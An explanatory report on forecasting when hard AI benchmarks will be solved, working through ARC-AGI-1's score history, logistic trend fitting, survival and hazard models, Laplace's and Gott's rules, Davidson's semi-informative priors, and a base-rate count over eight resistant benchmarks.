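# Forecasting when a resistant AI benchmark will fall: hazard rates, base rates and fat-tailed models

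## What it means for a benchmark to fall, and how smooth trends mislead

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other and over time. Plotting the highest score reached by each date gives the benchmark's best-score, or state-of-the-art (SOTA), curve, which by construction never goes down. Researchers and governments use these curves to judge how fast AI is improving, and forecasters extend them to estimate when a system will reach a chosen score, often that of a typical person. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such extrapolation as an established forecasting method. It also notes that many tests their makers expected to challenge models for years had scores near the maximum within months.

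*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,079 curves of best score over time by shape, drawing on 654 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Of these, 460 resembled steady growth, 378 rose early and then flattened near their ceiling, and 241 (22%) stayed flat for a long stretch and then climbed steeply. The sample excludes curves with fewer than five entries, so it misses benchmarks that stood unsolved with hardly anyone improving on the record.

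A benchmark is resistant if the best AI score stayed far below the target for at least a year after release, or for much longer than the benchmark's makers expected. It falls when the best accepted score first crosses a threshold fixed in advance, such as 85% or a stated human level. The fall is sudden if the best score covers most of the distance to the threshold within about six months, and method-driven if its main cause is a new technique rather than more computing power or data for an existing one.

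### The score history of ARC-AGI-1

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers help little.

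Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, did very badly on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an announcement by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that by September 2024 the best general model, OpenAI's o1-preview, had reached 18%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 14%. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize presented the results of a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that generates long chains of reasoning before it answers. It scored 75.7% on 100 hidden tasks in a run that took six samples, and 87.5% in a second run that took 1,024 samples and used about 172 times the compute.

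This fall seems to have been mostly method-driven. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that even the latest language models performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without a reasoning stage, despite years of growth in training data and compute. Compute did matter once the method existed, though the 172-fold increase added only 12 points. A confounder is that OpenAI had trained the preview model on three quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

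Programs built specially for the test have a different history. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Merging the top two entries gave 31%, and later contests raised the record on the 100 private tasks to only 34% by mid-2024 (*On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, 2024). A new contest with more than $1 million in prizes opened that June. Eleven days in, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024) announced a record of 39%, and the record reached 55.5% by the end of the contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). ARC Prize said in its o3 announcement that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could already score 81%.

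How sudden the fall looks therefore depends on which scores are plotted. With general models alone, starting from GPT-4o, scores rose 80 of the 85 points to the threshold in about seven months. Including the contest entries raises the starting point to 34% and leaves 51 points, still most of the distance. But that same summer, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having GPT-4o write some 2,000 candidate programs per task and checking them against the worked examples. From there, 42 of the 85 points remained, just under half, so the event narrowly fails the definition of a sudden fall. The jump on the day itself also shrinks, from 58 points over o1-preview to 22 over the 53.6% that Jeremy Berman held on the public leaderboard two days earlier, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

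The date ARC-AGI-1 fell depends on which scores count. The 75.7% run was within the leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit but missed the 85% threshold, while the 87.5% run passed the threshold at a cost that ARC Prize later put at $456,000. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored 41% to 53% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The benchmark therefore fell in December 2024 if spending is unlimited, but not until late 2025 if the cost limit applies. In December 2025, the software developer Simon Willison quoted ARC Prize's verification of GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5%, for $11.64 a task. No one won the contest's grand prize for reaching 85% in 2024, or in 2025, when the contest had moved on to the harder ARC-AGI-2.

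### Two kinds of forecast question

A threshold-date question asks when a benchmark will fall, for instance in which month a system will first score 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and the answer is a probability distribution over dates. A score-on-date question asks for the best score on a fixed day, and the answer is a distribution over scores. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2024), on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, is of the second type. It asked in June 2024 which of five score bands would contain the winner of that year's ARC contest. The outcome again depended on the acceptance rule, because the top score was 55.5% but the prize-winning score was 53.5%, and the boundary between two bands was at 55%. The crowd had put 94% on the upper band.

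A simple identity connects the two types. Write M(t) for the best accepted score at time t, c for the threshold and T for the date of the fall. The benchmark is still standing at t exactly when M(t) is below c, so

P(T > t) = P(M(t) < c).

Someone with a full probability distribution over scores for every future date also has a distribution over fall dates. In practice, people answer one question at a time, either what the score will be on a given date or when it will reach a threshold. A surprise can make forecasts of one type wrong without settling the other. If the top score jumps from 5% to 60%, most score forecasts will be badly wrong, but the question of when it will reach 85% will still be open.

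### Fitting an S-shaped curve

Trend extrapolation means fitting a smooth curve to past best scores and extending it. A straight line through percentages would eventually run past 100%, so forecasters generally use an S-shaped (logistic or sigmoid) curve, which starts flat, steepens and levels off again. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, set out the simplest procedure. They keep only the frontier points, meaning results that no earlier system had beaten, and then choose a and b to fit

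score = σ(a·t + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and t is the release date. The same curve is a straight line on another scale. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about −2.94 at 5% and about 1.73 at 85%, and has no floor or ceiling. Taking logits of both sides gives logit(score) = a·t + b. The forecaster draws a line through the logits and reads off the date at which it reaches 1.73.

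This works tolerably well on tests where scores are already rising. Pimpale and colleagues took data for 38 models on six benchmarks, repeatedly hid the later part, and forecast it from the earlier part. Using release dates alone, their forecasts for frontier models had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 12.5 percentage points. Using an intermediate measure of general ability reduced the error to 8.2 points.

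The procedure is much weaker near zero, as ARC-AGI-1 shows. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2024 had the two general-model scores, 0% for GPT-3 four years earlier and 5% for GPT-4o. The logit of 0% is minus infinity, so the forecaster must replace the zero with some small positive number. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a range of true success rates. The table shows the results of four choices of replacement value. Its figures are this report's calculations, which assume 100 independent tasks, exactly four years between the two scores and a line through both points.

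| Assumed true rate for GPT-3 | Chance of solving 0 of 100 tasks | Slope (logits per year) | Line reaches 85% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.99 | 2029 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.59 | 2032 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.41 | 2035 |
| 2% | 13% | 0.24 | 2044 |

The data don't rule out any of the rows, though their dates differ by up to 15 years and all four were too late. The dates vary so much because of the logit scale, on which going from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.70 and going from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.04. One task solved by luck near the bottom of the scale therefore tilts the line about as much as 18 tasks in the middle.

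More data helped less than one might hope. Take 0.5% for GPT-3 and replace GPT-4o's score with the 18% of o1-preview from September 2024, and the line reaches 85% in spring 2028. It passes through 22% in December 2024, when o3 scored 75.7%. A forecaster who threw out GPT-3 and fitted only GPT-4o and o1-preview, four months apart, would have got mid-2025, which is close, but from a slope that rests on two models. The contest series gives the latest date in this group: from 20% in 2020 to 34% in June 2024, the line needs until 2037. A higher starting point did not help, because four years of near-stagnation had made the slope so shallow. (These too are this report's own calculations, by the same two-point method.)

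This problem applies to S-curves in general. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data reveal a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about the midpoint or the ceiling. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the true midpoint arrived. Benchmarks are easier in one respect, because the ceiling is usually near 100%. The growth rate and midpoint still have to be estimated, and at scores of a few per cent even the growth rate is poorly measured.

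Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They used the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Most scores on the newest and hardest benchmarks lay on the flat part of the curve, and the researchers think the fit probably overstated how difficult those benchmarks were.

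Under their formula, a benchmark can also fall suddenly without any breakthrough. If its tasks are all about equally hard, α is large, and a model that can do one of them can soon do nearly all. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. At that steady pace, a benchmark with α = 1, the value they fix for the common-sense test WinoGrande, would take 7.1 years to go from 10% to 85%, and one with α = 5 would take 1.4 years (this report's calculation; the 5 is illustrative). A steep curve is therefore weak evidence of a new method. For ARC-AGI-1, the continued failure of models that lack the reasoning stage is better evidence.

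A curve fitted to past data cannot include a change in slope that has not happened yet. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts may be too conservative because they leave out the newer practice of using more compute while a model answers. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to AI capability, and its forecast depends on whether one expects another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Statisticians have a separate set of tools for estimating the chance of such an event.

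### Survival, hazard and censoring

Survival analysis deals with the waiting time until something happens: a death, a machine breaking down, or here the fall of a benchmark. Let T be the time from release to fall. The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that the benchmark is still standing at age t. It starts at 1 and can only decrease. If f(t) is the probability density of T, the hazard rate is

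h(t) = f(t)/S(t),

the chance per unit of time that the benchmark falls at age t, given that it has not fallen yet. The division by S(t) matters because f(t) is the view from the day of release, whereas a forecaster today already knows that the benchmark has lasted this long. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses "hazard rate" for the chance that an AI agent fails at each further step of a long task, which is a different thing.

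In an invented set of ten benchmarks, one falls in its first year, so the hazard for that year is 1/10 and S(1) = 0.9. Two of the remaining nine fall in their second year, so the hazard is 2/9, or 22%, and S(2) = 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7. Seven are left, but one came out only two years ago and has no third year to observe. This benchmark is censored, which means it had not fallen when the data ended and we know only a minimum for its survival time. It counts in the calculations for the first two years but not the third. If two of the other six fall in year three, the hazard is 2/6 and S(3) = 0.7 × 4/6 ≈ 0.47. The formula gives the same hazard, since the probability at release of falling in year three is 0.7 − 0.47 = 0.23, and 0.23/0.7 is about one third.

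Mishandling the censored case biases the result. Deleting it gives a three-year survival of 4/9, or 0.44, which is too low. Counting it as if it were known to have survived three years gives 0.50, which is too high. Using only the fallen benchmarks would be far worse, because all five fell within three years and a forecaster would conclude that no benchmark lasts longer.

Every trend forecast also implies a hazard rate, though forecasters seldom write it down. One line in the table reaches 85% in mid-2032. If its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years, the forecast implied in mid-2024 that the benchmark had about a 6 in 100,000 chance of falling by the end of that year. A flat hazard of 10% a year would have put that chance at about 5% (both figures are this report's calculations).

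## Estimating the chance per year from one benchmark's own survival

The simplest survival model gives a benchmark the same hazard rate λ at every age. To last t years, the benchmark has to get through each short interval dt along the way, with probability 1 − λ·dt each time. The product of those probabilities tends to

S(t) = e^(−λt).

With λ = 0.1 per year, the chance that the benchmark falls within a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The median wait is ln 2/λ, about 6.9 years, and the mean is 1/λ, or 10 years. Ord applied the same model to AI agents on long tasks and gave each agent a half-life.

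A constant rate has no memory. If λ really is 0.1, a benchmark that has stood for ten years is as likely to fall next year as one released yesterday. Past survival is useful to a forecaster only because λ is unknown, and long survival is evidence that it is low. (The worked numbers for benchmarks below are this report's own calculations. They apply the stated formulas to imaginary benchmarks.)

### Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

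Zero falls in five years is an observed rate of zero, which nobody should take literally. Laplace's rule of succession, from the early nineteenth century, is the usual way round this. Treat each year as a trial in which the benchmark falls with the same unknown probability p, and begin by regarding all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each trial without a fall makes high values of p less plausible. After n such trials, the average over the values of p, weighted by how plausible they still are, is

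P(fall in the next trial) = 1/(n + 2).

The rule works as if the forecaster had seen two extra trials before the start, one with a fall and one without. After five years without a fall, it gives a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of a fall in the next year. The chance of surviving m more trials is the product of the chances of surviving each one, with n rising by one each time. Most of the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

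But a trial could just as well be a month. Five years without a fall are then 60 trials, so the chance of surviving another 12 is 61/73, and the chance of a fall in the next year becomes 16.4%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. The chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if the whole decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 if each year does.

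The answers differ because the starting assumptions differ. Giving equal weight to all values of a yearly p implies a 50% chance of a fall in the first year, while doing the same for a monthly p implies a 92% chance. As the table shows, the disagreement is large for a new benchmark and small for an old one.

| Length of a trial | Chance of a fall in the next year, at release | After one year | After five years |
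|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 50% | 33% | 14.3% |
| Month | 92% | 48% | 16.4% |
| Day | 99.7% | 49.9% | 16.7% |

### The time-invariant rule

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on units by letting the trials become infinitely short, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. From here on, T stands for the years a benchmark has already lasted, as in their article, and no longer for the date of its fall. Divide those T years into n equal trials. A further t years then contain n·t/T trials, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of surviving them at

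(n + 1)/(n + n·t/T + 1).

As n grows, the ones stop mattering and the expression tends to

P(no fall in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T).

The short note *Survival Times and Probabilities* gets the same result directly from the exponential model. Suppose all positive values of λ are equally plausible at the start. A benchmark with rate λ lasts T years with probability e^(−λT), so after T years the density for λ is T·e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving t more years over that density gives

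∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · T·e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t),

which is the same formula.

Sevilla and Erdil preferred to start from a different prior (the distribution a forecaster holds before seeing the data), with density proportional to 1/λ. It is the only prior that stays the same when years are converted into months. But when the data contain no falls, it puts so much weight on rates near zero that the formula gives a 100% chance of surviving any period. They fix this by adding one virtual success, here an imaginary fall, to the data, which multiplies the density by λ and turns it into the flat prior used above. Much of the criticism of the rule is about this imaginary fall.

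### A benchmark unsolved for five years

For a benchmark that has survived five years (T = 5), the chance of a fall in the next year is 1 − 1/(1 + 1/5) = 1/6, or about 17%. It has an even chance of lasting another five years, since 1/(1 + 5/5) = 1/2. In general, the median further wait equals the benchmark's current age.

The mean further wait is infinite. It equals the area under the survival curve, which up to a horizon of X years is 5·ln(1 + X/5). This is 12 years for a horizon of 50 years and 23 years for a horizon of 500, and it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster using this rule should give medians and percentiles, because any finite mean depends on where the calculation was cut off.

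The next table compares the rule with an exponential model whose rate is known to be 20% a year, the same as the rule's average estimate of λ after five years.

| Further years | Still standing, rate known to be 20% | Still standing, rate unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 83% |
| 5 | 37% | 50% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 45 | 0.01% | 10% |

The two models nearly agree over one year but differ by a factor of about 800 over 45 years. Both columns assume that the benchmark's true hazard is constant, so the fat tail in the last column, which covers very late falls, comes entirely from uncertainty about λ. The rule also allows for an early fall, which a tight trend forecast almost rules out, but that chance comes from an ordinary hazard of about one in six.

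Ord (2023) explains the mechanism in *The Lindy Effect*, named for the tendency of things that have lasted long to last longer still. Each year of survival makes high rates less likely, so the estimated rate falls even though the benchmark has not become any harder. The average rate also falls in a population where each member has its own constant rate, because the members with the highest rates tend to drop out first. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version for agents and tasks, in which any survival curve of the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) with β no greater than 1 can be an average of constant-hazard curves. The time-invariant rule is the case with β = 1 and h = T.

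The mean is infinite only because the prior allows rates arbitrarily close to zero. As Ord points out, if the rate is certain to exceed some minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential. If a forecaster is sure that any benchmark people still work on has a hazard of at least 3% a year, the five-year-old benchmark's chance of falling next year rises only from 17% to 19%, and the median wait drops from 5 years to 3.9. The mean drops from infinity to 8.5 years, because it is sensitive to the far tail, which depends more on the prior than on the benchmark.

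### Gott's formula and the question of time scales

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993 with a different justification. He argued that if we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, the probability that it will last at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). Setting Y = t/T gives the time-invariant rule. Gott tested his 95% intervals on the 44 New York plays running when his paper appeared, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within them. However, these intervals are very wide. For a five-year-old benchmark, the interval for its remaining life would run from about seven weeks to 195 years.

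Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that the random-moment argument works only for someone who doesn't know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on the prior for total duration, after removing durations shorter than that age. Gott's formula assumes a prior proportional to 1/duration², which suits things with no identifiable time scale. In 1999, Caves listed 24 pet dogs and offered Gott a separate $1,000 bet on each of the six older than ten that it would not reach twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered him odds of 2 to 1. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

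The interval between model generations, the cycle of prize contests and, above all, the survival times of other benchmarks provide time scales for a forecast, even though benchmarks have no fixed lifespan. Caves's baseball example shows how such information changes an estimate. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that every club had the same chance each year raised the estimate to 26%. They won in 2005, though one result proves little. The second estimate takes account of the number of clubs competing, which implies a typical wait of about 30 years, a time scale that Gott's formula leaves out.

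### Young benchmarks and the first-trial probability

The virtual success distorts the estimate most when a benchmark is new. One month after release, the rule gives a 92% chance of a fall within the following year. After six months it still gives 67%. These estimates are far too high for a test on which the best model scores 2%. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period is short. They defend it as a rule of thumb for cases where the observation period is long enough to outweigh the prior, and advise against using it to forecast much further ahead than that period.

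Many resistant benchmarks are only two or three years old, so this defence does not cover them. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaces the assumption instead. It estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person, by 2036. Laplace's rule gave 20%, based on 64 years without success since the field began in 1956. Davidson objected that the rule would also have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, and that this excess optimism inflates every later estimate.

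He therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, 1/N. A second input, the number of virtual successes v, controls how fast the estimate drops as failures accumulate. After n failed trials, the chance of success in the next one is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2, v = 1. Davidson's estimate for AGI by 2036 fell from 20% to 4% with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

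Suppose a forecaster would have given a benchmark a 1 in 10 chance of falling in its first year. If it has survived five years and v = 1, the chance for the next year is 1/15, or 6.7%, and the median further wait is 14 years. If the first-year chance was 1 in 4, the figures are 11% and 8 years. The choice of v matters less within Davidson's favoured range of 0.5 to 1. In the 1-in-10 case, v = 0.5 gives 5%. A large v represents great confidence in the initial guess, so failures barely change the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of an initial chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

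A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut thing with a sensible probability. Working in continuous time takes most of the force out of this. In *Survival Times and Probabilities*, the flat prior on λ becomes one that declines as e^(−wλ), and w then acts exactly like w extra years of past survival:

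P(no fall in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/(T + w)).

With v = 1, a first-year chance of 1/N corresponds to w = N − 1. The 1-in-10 benchmark therefore starts with nine years of assumed survival, and at age five the forecaster treats it as if it had survived fourteen. This formula does not require dividing time into trials, gives the same answer in months as in years, and gives a sensible answer on the day of release.

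The forecaster still has to estimate N. Davidson used reference classes, including notable mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a scientific field was openly trying to build. About 1 in 170 open conjectures is solved each year. His final range for AGI was 1/1000 to 1/100, and he called the supporting arguments fairly weak. For a benchmark, other benchmarks are a much closer reference class, and the forecaster can estimate N from their pooled fall rates. N needs care because going from 1 in 4 to 1 in 10 changed the five-year estimate more than any plausible change in v did.

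The forecaster must also choose two smaller inputs, the date to count from and the chance that the benchmark will never fall. If a benchmark came out five years ago but nobody worked on it seriously for the first three, T is arguably 2, and the time-invariant rule gives a 33% chance of a fall in the next year, not 17%. A benchmark might never fall if, for instance, wrong answers in its scoring key put the threshold out of reach. Suppose the forecaster put the chance of never falling at 10% at release. In the 1-in-10 case, five years without a fall raise that chance to 15%, which lowers the chance of a fall next year from 6.7% to 5.7%.

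None of these formulas uses the benchmark's score, so two equally old benchmarks get the same forecast even if the best score is 80% on one and 3% on the other. Davidson lists the same weakness in his own framework, which doesn't account for how close a field is to its goal.

### Growing effort and a rising hazard

Under the time-invariant rule, the estimated chance of a fall in the next year drops from 50% at age one to 17% at age five and 9% at age ten. Over the same years, the number of researchers and the money spent on AI may have multiplied. If the benchmark's true hazard is constant, the estimate drops only because the forecaster has more evidence that the benchmark is hard, and surviving stronger attempts is even better evidence. If growing effort raises the hazard, the formula doesn't account for the increase.

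One repair is to let the hazard itself change with age. The Weibull model, standard in reliability engineering, has

h(t) = a·k·t^(k−1) and S(t) = exp(−a·t^k).

The shape k sets the direction. The hazard is constant for k = 1, rises for k above 1 and falls for k below 1. With k = 2, it grows in proportion to age. If the scale a is unknown and all positive values start out equally plausible, the earlier integral works again with T^k in place of T, and

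P(no fall in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−k).

With k = 2, the five-year-old benchmark has a 1 − (5/6)² = 31% chance of falling next year. The median further wait is 2.1 years, and the mean is now finite, at 5 years.

This raises the odds, but they still fall with age. At age ten, the same model gives 17%. Ord proves that, in general, if the scale is uncertain in this way, a hazard that grows as any power of time still leaves a power-law tail, and long survival still lengthens the expected remaining lifetime. The forecaster's estimate rises with age only if the prior also rules out most of the high values of a. Fixing the first-year chance, as Davidson does, is one way to do that. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and k = 2, the survival probability becomes (99 + T²)/(99 + (T + t)²).

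| Age of the benchmark | Time-invariant rule | Weibull, k = 2, scale unknown | Weibull, k = 2, first-year chance 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 75% | 2.9% |
| 5 years | 17% | 31% | 8.1% |
| 10 years | 9.1% | 17% | 9.5% |
| 20 years | 4.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% |

In the last column, the chance of a fall in the next year climbs for about a decade and then slowly declines. The Open Philanthropy report gets the same pattern from a different model, in which AGI requires several separate achievements. Success is very unlikely in the first years because all of them would have to come at once. This model may also fit a benchmark whose tasks require several different abilities.

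The weak point of the Weibull repair is that k cannot be estimated from a single benchmark that has not fallen. Pooled data help less than they appear to. Zhao shows that a population curve of the form 1/(1 + t/h) is compatible with a Weibull hazard of any shape k ≥ 1 for the individual members, if the members differ in suitable ways. For AI agents, running the same task repeatedly can distinguish these possibilities under certain assumptions, but a benchmark falls only once. So k has to be estimated from other evidence, most naturally from data on how fast effort is growing.

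The other repair measures time by the work done instead of by calendar years. If E is the total effort so far and ΔE is the effort expected over the coming year, the chance of surviving that year is 1/(1 + ΔE/E). Suppose yearly effort doubles, as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units over five years. The total is 31 units, next year adds 32, and the chance of a fall is 32/63, or 51%. The chance stays near 50% in later years if the doubling continues, because each new year brings about as much effort as all the earlier ones together. A comment on the forum copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes the similar point that if the number of people interested in a question grows exponentially, the median one lives only one doubling before the answer arrives.

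Slower growth has a much smaller effect. The Open Philanthropy report's preferred proxy for the number of AI researchers is the count of peer-reviewed papers, which had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. At that rate, the five-year-old benchmark has a 21% chance of falling in the next year, compared with 17% when counting calendar years. Spending on the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The forecaster has to decide which of these drives progress on the benchmark. Neither measures the work done on one particular test, and that work can jump when somebody offers a prize.

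The estimate also depends on how effort is divided into trials. Davidson counted each 1% increase in cumulative effort as one trial, rather than each researcher-year, because he assumed that equal percentage increases bring similar amounts of progress. Counted this way, steady exponential growth produces the same number of trials every year, so the odds again fall with age. In the doubling example, counting doublings of total effort from the end of the first year gives 17% instead of 51%. Counting trials by effort still raised Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with compute, partly because he expected both to grow unusually fast. The compute estimate also rose partly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date.

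Model releases are easier to count because each one is a natural trial, so Laplace's original rule applies without any trouble over units. If 40 leading models have failed a benchmark and 20 more are due next year, the chance that it survives all 20 is 41/61, so the chance of a fall is 33%. This calculation treats the releases as independent attempts, but models built in the same way tend to fail in the same way. If the 40 models represent only four distinct methods and one new method is due next year, the rule gives a 1/6 chance of a fall, or 17%.

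## Counting sudden falls across past benchmarks and technologies

Davidson's formula needs a first-year probability, which a forecaster can estimate from a record of many benchmarks but not from one benchmark that has never fallen. The forecaster divides the number of benchmarks that fell by the total time all the benchmarks in the record stood unsolved. This gives a base rate in falls per benchmark-year, where a benchmark-year is one benchmark standing unsolved for one year. Nearly all the room for error is in deciding which benchmarks and which years to count.

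### Entry rule, starting clock and cutoff

The rule for including a benchmark should use only facts that someone could have known before the outcome. Lists of famous cases break this rule. Killed by LLM, for example, documents tests that language models have largely solved since 2018, according to UMBC Center for AI's *Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems* (2025). Such a list is useful for dates, but it leaves out the benchmarks that survived, so we cannot calculate a rate from it.

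If a list includes only benchmarks that stood for at least a year, no benchmark on it can have fallen in its first year. Counting that year as time at risk adds months in which a fall was impossible, which lowers the estimated rate. Time at risk should instead start one year after each benchmark's release, a correction that statisticians call delayed entry or left truncation.

A benchmark's observation period ends when it falls or, if it is still standing (a censored case), at a cutoff date. All the benchmarks need the same cutoff, because a fall is much more likely to make news than continued failure. If a forecaster follows one benchmark to December because a headline announced its fall, but follows the rest only to March, the data include the extra fall but omit the time the other benchmarks survived after March.

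### A count of eight resistant benchmarks

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives scores and human baselines for many current tests. The count below draws on tests from the survey's sections on reasoning and AI agents, with a cutoff of 1 March 2026, near the end of the survey's data. Each test's threshold is the human level that the survey reports, or 85% if it reports none. The count includes a test if it was at least a year old at the cutoff, had an early best score below half the threshold according to the survey or the benchmark's own record, and had not reached the threshold a year after its release.

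ARC-AGI-1 appears in the survey only as the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. Its scores and fall date are the ones given earlier. The starting score for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Released | Early best score | Threshold | Latest score by the cutoff | Outcome | Months at risk after first birthday |
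|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | Nov 2019 | 20% | 85% | 90.5% | Fell Dec 2024 | 49 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Jul 2023 | 15% | 78.2% | 74.3% | Standing | 20 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Nov 2023 | 38.8% | 81.2% | 93% | Fell Dec 2024 | 1 |
| OSWorld (tasks on a computer desktop) | Apr 2024 | 12% | 72.4% | 66.3% | Standing | 11 |
| GAIA (multistep assistant questions) | May 2024 | 20% | 92% | 74.5% | Standing | 10 |
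| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Aug 2024 | 15% | 85% | 93% | Fell about Feb 2026 | 6 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | Oct 2024 | 17% | 85% | 64.4% | Standing | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Jan 2025 | under 10% | 85% | 38.3% | Standing | 2 |

"Standing" means that a benchmark had not fallen by 1 March 2026. The month for Cybench is an estimate, since the survey records only that the score had reached 93% by early 2026. GAIA's last listed score dates from September 2025, so its inclusion as standing in March is an assumption.

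The last column adds up to 104 months, or 8.7 benchmark-years. There were three falls in that time, or 0.35 per benchmark-year. The rate would have been 0.64 without the five tests that had not fallen, and 0.18 if time had been counted from each test's release instead of from one year later. All rates derived from the table are this report's own calculations.

The data are thin, and ARC-AGI-1 alone supplies almost half of the time at risk. The survey's editors also chose their tests knowing how AI had developed. They had reason to drop tests that models solved early, which would lower the rate, and tests that everybody forgot, which would raise it. Anyone who compiles such a list in 2026 knows the outcomes, and a mechanical rule can only limit how much that knowledge biases the selection.

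### Combining the count with a prior

With three falls, the raw rate could easily be off by a factor of two, so it makes sense to combine it with a prior. If every benchmark has the same constant hazard λ, the number of falls k in E benchmark-years follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of the observed record is proportional to λ^k·e^(−λE). The convenient prior is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to

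λ^(α−1)·e^(−βλ).

Its mean is α/β, and it works as if the forecaster had already seen α falls in β benchmark-years. Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + E in place of β. The estimated rate is therefore

(α + k)/(β + E),

and averaging e^(−λt) over the new distribution gives the chance that a benchmark on the list survives another t years:

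P(no fall in the next t years) = ((β + E)/(β + E + t))^(α+k).

With one benchmark, no falls and α = 1, this reduces to the time-invariant rule with β years of assumed extra survival.

Suppose the forecaster's prior is equivalent to seeing one fall in five benchmark-years. Adding the three falls observed in 8.7 benchmark-years gives an estimate of (1 + 3)/(5 + 8.7) = 0.29 a year, and a 25% chance of a fall in the next year. The middle 90% of the distribution for λ runs from 0.10 to 0.57. If the prior is instead equivalent to one fall in twenty benchmark-years, the estimate drops to 0.14 a year. With only about nine benchmark-years of data, a confident prior still has a large effect on the estimate.

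The figures above cover falls of any kind. Sudden falls are fewer and harder to identify. ARC-AGI-1 narrowly misses the definition of a sudden fall when every accepted score is counted. GPQA scores rose from 38.8% to above the expert level in 13 months, and Cybench scores rose from 15% to 93% in about 18, but these figures are too coarse to show whether most of either climb happened within six months. The number of sudden falls could therefore be anywhere from zero to three, which gives an estimated rate of 0.07 to 0.29 a year with the same prior. The three falls are also less independent than the formula requires, because o3 took both ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA past their thresholds on the same date.

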